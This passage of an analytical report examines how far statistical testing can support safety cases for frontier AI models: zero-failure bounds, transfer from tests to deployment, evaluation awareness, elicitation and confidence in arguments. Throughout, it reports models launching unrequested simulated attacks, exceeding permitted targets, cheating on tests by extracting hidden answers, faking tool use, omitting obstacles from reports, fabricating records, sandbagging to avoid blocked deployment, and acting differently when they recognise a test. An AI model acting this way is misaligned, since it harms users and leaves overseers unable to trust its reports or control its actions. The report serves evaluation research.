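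Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the zero-failure formula to a published record in which two Google models from the Gemini 1.0 family each failed all ten runs at all four milestones of a task. With 40 tests per model and 97.5 per cent confidence, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.088 on the success rate. They prove that equal success rates across the milestones are the worst case for their basic bound when failure erases all progress. Under that condition, the record supports campaigns of up to 169 attempts with the chance of finishing the task kept below 1 in 100, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 failures support only 10 attempts.

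The difference grows for longer campaigns. To certify a risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failure-free tests if a failed step erases all the agent's progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. Many real tasks are probably closer to the second case, because an agent that writes files or keeps notes does not lose everything when one step fails.

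The calculation also requires that the agent's chance of success in use never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say the evaluation does not test it. A cap on the average chance is not enough. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in one campaign out of ten, and then succeeds at every step. Two milestones would each show a 10 per cent success rate, and multiplying these rates gives 1 per cent, but the agent would complete the task in 10 per cent of campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

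#### Certifying against a limit set in advance

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage regulatory procedure based on such statistics. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations over which it applies. The developer then samples inputs from that range and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if this bound is below the acceptable probability. The procedure separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the measurement, which another party can repeat without access to the model's weights.

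The measurement uses RoMA and gRoMA, existing tools for networks that sort inputs into categories. RoMA makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer each time. If these scores are normally distributed, or become so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often a wrong answer would pass a set threshold. This lets it estimate a failure probability from a sample with no failures. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average is likely to be from its true value.

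In a test on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When language models were given sentences with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer applies then. They suggest changing the range of variations until the scores are normally distributed, although a certificate for an easier set of inputs is a weaker claim.

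Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but they present it as a proof of concept and do not certify an actual system. They say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure for this limit. At 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs to reach a margin of 10⁻⁹, while the zero-failure bound would need about 4.6 billion failure-free tests. Hoeffding's inequality needs far more because it makes no use of the fact that failures are rare. The true target is stricter still, since a camera system processes many images an hour and its failure rate per image must be correspondingly lower.

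The validation experiment also had errors of up to 1 per cent, ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹, so it does not show that the normal distribution still holds that far into the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which are much of what a safety case for a frontier model has to cover. Their scheme seems better suited to narrow systems and modest limits, where the required samples are practical to collect and the authority can describe the inputs.

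### Why danger is easier to show than safety

A few runs can be enough to show that a failure rate is high. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model, with some of its safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. At that rate, a tester has a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in nine runs. Three attacks in ten runs would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate in those conditions is above 8 per cent. One attack in ten runs would rule out a rate below 0.5 per cent at the same confidence.

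Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time when testers make minor changes to the wording. At a 5 per cent rate, 59 tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one switch. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests with no switches.

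The two kinds of claim also differ in how closely the tests must match real use. One successful attack, even in an artificial test, proves that the model can carry out such an attack in some circumstances. A set of tests without failures supports a claim about real use only if the tests resemble it, so a tester trying to show safety has to make the tests realistic as well as run far more of them. A reviewer can therefore reject a claimed failure rate with much less work than a developer needs to support it.

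Checking a fix can take many more tests than finding the problem. Suppose that a developer's retraining reduced an attack rate of 29.2 per cent to 1 in 10,000. Nine runs would probably have revealed the original behaviour, and nine runs after retraining would almost certainly show no attacks. But nine runs would also show no attacks about nine times out of ten if the rate were still 1 per cent. To tell those two rates apart, the developer would need hundreds of runs, each a complete simulated task.

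## Why test results may not hold in actual use

The zero-failure bound holds for actual use only if use draws on the same population of cases as the tests, and even a small mismatch can invalidate a strong claim. Suppose three million clean tests rule out a failure rate above one in a million for the kinds of request a tester tried, but one request in a thousand is of a kind the tester left out. The tests put no limit on the failure rate for those requests, so the overall rate could be as high as one in a thousand. Running more tests of the same kinds would not lower that figure.

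Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gave very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs. The versions, tasks and safeguards differed, so the results do not conflict, but a developer who had only the first result would have had no warning of the second.

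### Changing users, new tools and attackers

After a model is released, people use it for new kinds of work and connect it to new tools. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well OpenAI could forecast a model's behaviour in ChatGPT despite such changes. They removed identifying details from real conversations with an older model, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the newer model's release, they graded its real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

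The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than between successive models. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions while they were in use, which probably explains part of the variation. A rate that was accurate at release may therefore be too high or too low a few months later, and nobody can predict which.

Williams and colleagues also worked out how much of their error came from changes in what people asked. For GPT-5.4, those changes alone would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5, but the worst actual forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 after release. They think this happened mainly because the system they tested on differed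 from the one that served the public. All these models were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting similar accuracy when a new model has abilities or tools that its predecessors lacked.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is too low for attackers, because they choose their inputs. Someone who has found the right wording may be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it appears only once in a million ordinary requests. Testing on prompts that have caused trouble before leads to the opposite error, because they produce failures far more often than ordinary use does. OpenAI keeps a collection of such prompts, and Williams and colleagues checked whether it could at least predict which problems would become more or less common after a release. Among the misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the difficult prompts predicted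 the direction of change 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The replayed conversations predicted it correctly 92 per cent of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour.

### Long tasks and frequent updates

Short tests make the failure rate of long tasks look too low. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 20-step test catches it in about one run in 500. A real task of 2,000 steps would go wrong about 18 per cent of the time. This assumes that the chance per step stays constant, but it may well rise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

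During limited internal use, an OpenAI model trained to work alone for long periods failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and found that better results on them went along with safer behaviour in use. It also recommended that tests match the length of real runs. But if each run lasts a day, the 2,995 runs without a failure that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 take about eight years of computing, although a developer can spread them over many machines.

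Developers also replace or adjust their models every few months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card (the safety report published with a new model) for the successors to GPT-6 Astra. The successors behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. They were also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. An update can raise or lower a failure rate, so a developer who applies an old rate to a new version does not know whether it is too high or too low.

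When developers use the same tests to choose which version to release and to measure its failure rate, the measured rate is likely to be too low. The blogger nostalgebraist describes a system card in which the developer ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide further training. The developer seemed to follow an unstated rule of continuing until enough of the tests passed. Suppose each snapshot fails one time in 100, and retraining never improves it. Any one snapshot then has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests without a failure. If the developer tries up to five snapshots and releases the first to pass, it has a 90 per cent chance of finding one that passes. That model's clean record looks like strong evidence of a low failure rate, although the model still fails one time in 100. A developer can avoid the problem by holding back a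 fresh set of tests for the final version, but only if it does not resume training when that version fails them.

### Abilities that a test does not bring out

Testers have to work to bring out the most a model can do. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a dangerous ability look rarer or weaker than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might succeed with more training, better tools or a way of using it that nobody has tried.

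In one test, GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a type of software flaw called a buffer overflow. It first succeeded on 5 per cent of the flaws. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded on 71 per cent with one attempt per flaw and on all of them with several attempts.

Failing to find a dangerous ability in a model is strong evidence of its absence only if the evaluator's elicitation methods would probably have revealed it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has such an ability. If the evaluator's methods would reveal it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If they would reveal it one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators have no principled way to tell which situation they are in.

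Barnett and Thiergart consider the risk of tests missing dangerous abilities less serious for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. Evaluators who assess misuse need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, which is possible in principle. They might have versions without safety training, which attackers cannot get unless someone steals or publishes the weights. For a model with harmful aims of its own, evaluators would have to be better at using the model's abilities than the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt the common assumption that weaker forms of a dangerous ability will appear early enough to give warning, because the weak and strong forms could arrive together.

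Later results support the claim about upper bounds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with neutral supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software specific to its provider. Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might need less of this support, but it still made a large difference on this benchmark.

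Their claim about lower bounds has held up less well, because a success can also be hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

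| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that used exploits left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which the test is reliable. How to count exploits depends partly on the safety claim. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest engineering work should count an exploit as a failure. But if the claim is that the model cannot break out of its restrictions, an exploit is evidence of that ability, and counting it as a failure understates the danger.

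METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So evaluators can sometimes estimate a rough upper limit on a model's abilities, contrary to the strictest reading of Barnett and Thiergart, but they need evidence from outside the test. Such an estimate would also miss a sudden break in the trend.

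Even without cheating, METR's tests are running out of difficult tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work, so a model's time horizon may be longer on the tests than in a workplace. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

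### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A 2025 study by researchers at Apollo Research and the training programme MATS gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models guessed "test" too often.

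This recognition can increase without anyone training for it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an example in September 2025, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes it in more detail. The example comes from part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. This part rewarded the model for success at tasks that exercise its capabilities and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. During this training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share of capability tests that it identified as alignment tests stayed at zero. A broader habit, which the paper calls metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It consists of reasoning, from outside the task's scenario, about how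 someone will grade or monitor the task.

The rise in evaluation awareness does not by itself show whether the tests overstated or understated the failure rate, since the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during this training without a significant net change. Other experiments altered awareness directly. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites several studies that link models' stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In these cases, the tests understate the failure rate.

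A model's suspicion that it is being tested may change the measured rate of unsafe behaviour only slightly. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and occurred in a fifth of the test episodes, the measured rate would be 36 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without suspicion. The episodes with suspicion may also have differed in other ways. In one, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

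In OpenAI's most direct comparison of tests with real use, the test instead overestimated how often models ignored warnings. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the November 2026 study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test called "Respecting warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations in logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases from real use.

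What the models inferred about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Overall, they succeeded in 46.1 per cent of attempts. The rate was 61.3 per cent when their reasoning correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. A model that makes this mistake may treat the warning as part of the attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match tests to real cases only approximately. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, discusses a similar effect. An agent that infers a test of its performance may take more risks to finish the task, while one that infers a safety test may refuse work that it could do safely. A developer that does not know what its model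 took the test to be about therefore cannot tell whether the results overstate or understate how safely the model will behave in actual use.

Awareness can also lead a model to underperform on purpose, or sandbag, which lowers its measured capability. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. Between the end of its capability training and its release, misaligned actions in this test rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of samples, and metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. When a low score would block deployment instead, measured awareness did not increase during capability training.

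Researchers mostly detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss any awareness the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research found written signs of awareness in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. But METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. In another of the o3 tests, which tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent after safety training, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing this kind of reasoning down. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business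 Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Attempts to make tests match use

Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. This removes obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise a test as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the last. Developers therefore have to keep checking that their tests still predict behaviour in use.

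Replaying real conversations avoids many of the clues that a model is being tested, because people wrote the requests for their own purposes. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour generally agreed within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, and the replay forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for most of the rates that had changed more.

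Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and services that the original conversation depended on. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a model was shown one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent. In its later account, OpenAI still warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation.

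Replay gives the developer a sample that resembles ordinary use, which is most of what the statistical bound requires. The sample does not include requests that nobody has made yet. It will also probably miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Outside researchers also lack the developer's logs. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an independent check on common problems.

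In capability tests, evaluators can fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of the dangerous task. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss and may overcome sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can provide the examples, as with known security flaws. It fails for a kind of attack that nobody has discovered, because there are no examples to train on.

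OpenAI also gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour by changing tasks and environments as they go. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The company plans to make these searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. They can reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use, but like any deliberate search for hard cases, they do not by themselves give a failure rate.

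Even unrealistic tests can help a developer choose between two versions of a model or notice that an update has made it worse. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, the models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to respect warnings more often in production. But a quantitative safety case needs the rate in production, which a ranking does not provide. The developer also cannot estimate that rate by applying a standard correction to test scores, because the gap between test and production was 10.2 points for one model and 37.4 for another.

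## How doubts about the argument limit its number

A failure rate measured in tests applies to the deployed model only if the argument linking the tests to actual use is sound. A developer's claim of a one-in-a-million chance of harm therefore depends on that condition. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this condition matters when the claimed probability is very small. The paper is about asteroid impacts and particle colliders, but its reasoning applies to any system.

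### Harm when the argument is flawed

An argument is either sound or flawed, and harm can occur in both situations. To get the overall probability of harm, multiply the probability of each situation by the chance of harm within it and add the results:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". A developer's calculation supplies only P(harm | sound).

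Suppose a developer claims that the probability of severe harm is 10⁻⁶. A reviewer is 95 per cent confident in the argument and thinks the chance of harm is 1 per cent if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, to the reviewer's estimate, and the chance that it is sound adds only 0.95 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in 2,000, some 500 times the developer's claim.

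With the reviewer's two figures held constant, the claim itself soon stops mattering:

| Developer's claim | Overall probability of harm | Ratio to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 690 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 |

More tests or a cleverer calculation can move a developer down the left-hand column without making anyone safer. To get the overall probability down to two in a million, the reviewer would need to be 99.99 per cent confident in the argument, or have reason to think that a flaw in it would lead to harm only once in 50,000 times.

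To work out the risk, a reviewer therefore needs P(harm | flawed), the probability of harm if the argument is flawed, as well as the claimed probability and the confidence in the argument. P(harm | flawed) is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the estimate depends on what else the reviewer knows about the system. An engineer who finds a mistake in a bridge's stress calculation can still rely on the safety margin and the record of similar bridges, but a developer without technical assurance has much less to rely on.

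Ord and colleagues faced this difficulty with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. They assumed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Since the Earth then had about 6.5 billion people, P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed) would have to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the physicists' contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it.

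Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so doubt usually raises the estimate. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply does not help a developer whose model might assist a cyberattack, because that risk has a plausible mechanism.

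Their reasoning also applies to their own paper, as they point out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and a reader should take a claimed 10⁻⁹ at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶. The reader's estimate should then be about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the claimed figure.

### How often arguments contain flaws

To roughly estimate P(flawed), Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions at the time came from honest error. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Safety cases differ from biomedical papers, and reviewers may check them more carefully.

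Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the simplified model of the situation that people build from the theory, and the calculations. If T, M and C stand for each of these being adequate, and calculation errors are independent of the others, then:

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Each kind of failure has happened. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

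Experts can also miss a flaw in a safety case they have read closely. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Part of the argument was that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, however high the risk. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² a year, so the original conclusion was right, but the published argument had not been enough to justify it.

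When a claim is based on tests of a frontier model, the doubt is mostly about the theory and about whether the tests represent actual use. The calculation is usually the least doubtful part, because anyone can check the zero-failure bound in a minute.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a test-based argument can depend on a doubtful theory. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because that would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation. DeepMind used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a case of severe harm without stealth. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2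 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. The outage was an accident, and DeepMind's case concerned deliberate harm, but it still weakens DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight would stop a human or model without exceptional stealth. If that premise is false, the model could cause severe harm even if every test result were accurate.

Flaws may also become harder to spot. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent but have no genuine understanding behind them. A well-organised safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. If they had a language model draft it because they were short of time, a reviewer can infer less from its quality and should probably assign a higher P(flawed).

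### Combining confidence in the parts of a case

Estimating confidence in each part of a safety case and combining the results is a more systematic way to set P(sound) than relying on an overall impression. Barrett and colleagues tried this in 2025 with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases. A team first builds a positive case, in which every inference is logically valid and the evidence for each basic claim is strong enough to treat the claim as true. The team and outside challengers then search for defeaters, record any minor doubts that remain, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

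Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a cyber misuse case. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that has not been invented, so this part relied on withdrawing the model quickly if such an attack appeared. Its claim was that the company would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims supported this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within five more, and it takes the model offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds.

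Defeaters can attack such an argument in several ways. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an attack that monitoring missed for weeks. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, for instance because a company kept poor records of a shutdown drill. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is good. For example, staff who shut a model down promptly in a drill might hesitate in a real emergency, when executives want to keep it running. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it in the argument without support, and no confidence figure can compensate for that.

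The residual doubts are hard to handle for novel attacks because the team has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be if monitoring missed an attack, without knowing what the attack is. This is again the problem of estimating P(harm | flawed), which Barrett and colleagues suspect will recur across frontier AI.

#### The product and the sum of doubts

The claims at the bottom of a case, which rest directly on evidence, are called leaf claims. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 0.6 for prompt detection, 0.9 for prompt revision and 0.8 for prompt shutdown. All three must be true for the seven-day claim to hold. If they are independent, the product rule gives the probability that they are all true:

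0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

The sum of doubts rule instead adds the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from one:

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.30

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the sum of doubts does not require it. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, however the claims are related, so the chance that all three are true is at least 0.30. It is at most 0.6, because all three cannot be true more often than the least likely one.

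These calculations leave out four assumptions that the argument depends on, called side-claims. They include the assumptions that the three activities follow each other without delay and that the shutdown drill represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues assigned the side-claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. With all seven components included, the product rule lowers confidence in the seven-day claim to 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, and subtracting this from 1 would give a negative confidence, so the sum-of-doubts rule sets it to zero.

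The same argument therefore scores 0.43 if a developer leaves its assumptions unstated and 0.17 if the developer lists them. Adding any uncertain claim lowers the score, so a more thorough case tends to score lower. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors can raise the score by hand to credit a case that proceeds in small, well-justified steps. But assessors must then decide how much to raise it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that this makes the results harder to reproduce.

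Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven components would need about 99.3 per cent, by either rule:

Product: 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

Sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

If seven components each had 95 per cent confidence, the product would be only about 70 per cent. A complete case would have many more components. With a hundred, each would need about 99.95 per cent confidence for the product to reach 95 per cent.

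High confidence of this kind is easiest to reach for claims that someone can check directly, such as a model's test score. The claim about prompt shutdown is a prediction about what executives will do when shutting down is expensive. To show from trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a company shuts down on time in at least 99.3 per cent of cases, someone would need to observe more than 400 prompt shutdowns in a row. Nobody will observe that many real emergencies, so the figure has to come from judgement.

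### Probabilities from a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues looked for a repeatable way to obtain such judgements. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each to act as a particular expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the spread of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers changed less between rounds.

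Barrett and colleagues used the panel to estimate how likely eight defeaters were to hold against the cyber misuse case, and proposed using the same method for leaf claims. The 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 did not come from the panel. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth, for the possibility that a model schemes and evades the extra training meant to bring out its abilities, was 19 per cent. When they ran the whole procedure ten times, each estimate varied by only a few percentage points.

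That consistency shows that the procedure gives repeatable results, which human experts often do not. The estimates could still be wrong, because 50 instances of one model probably share the same gaps in knowledge whatever roles they play.

Barrett and colleagues tested accuracy on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All had been posted after the model's training data ended and had since been settled. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning that events happened at rates closer to the probabilities the panel gave them. The users had an advantage, since for some questions they could draw on more than six months of later news.

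The test covered general events, however, not whether a company would follow its shutdown procedure or whether a safety evaluation had missed an ability. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. One who gives every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happen, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel tended to give less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus users. Barrett and colleagues describe their confidence in the method as preliminary and expect that human experts, possibly assisted by language models, will be needed for now. An estimate that is off by five points is too inaccurate to support a leaf claim that needs 99.3 per cent confidence.

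### How much evidence would rule out scheming

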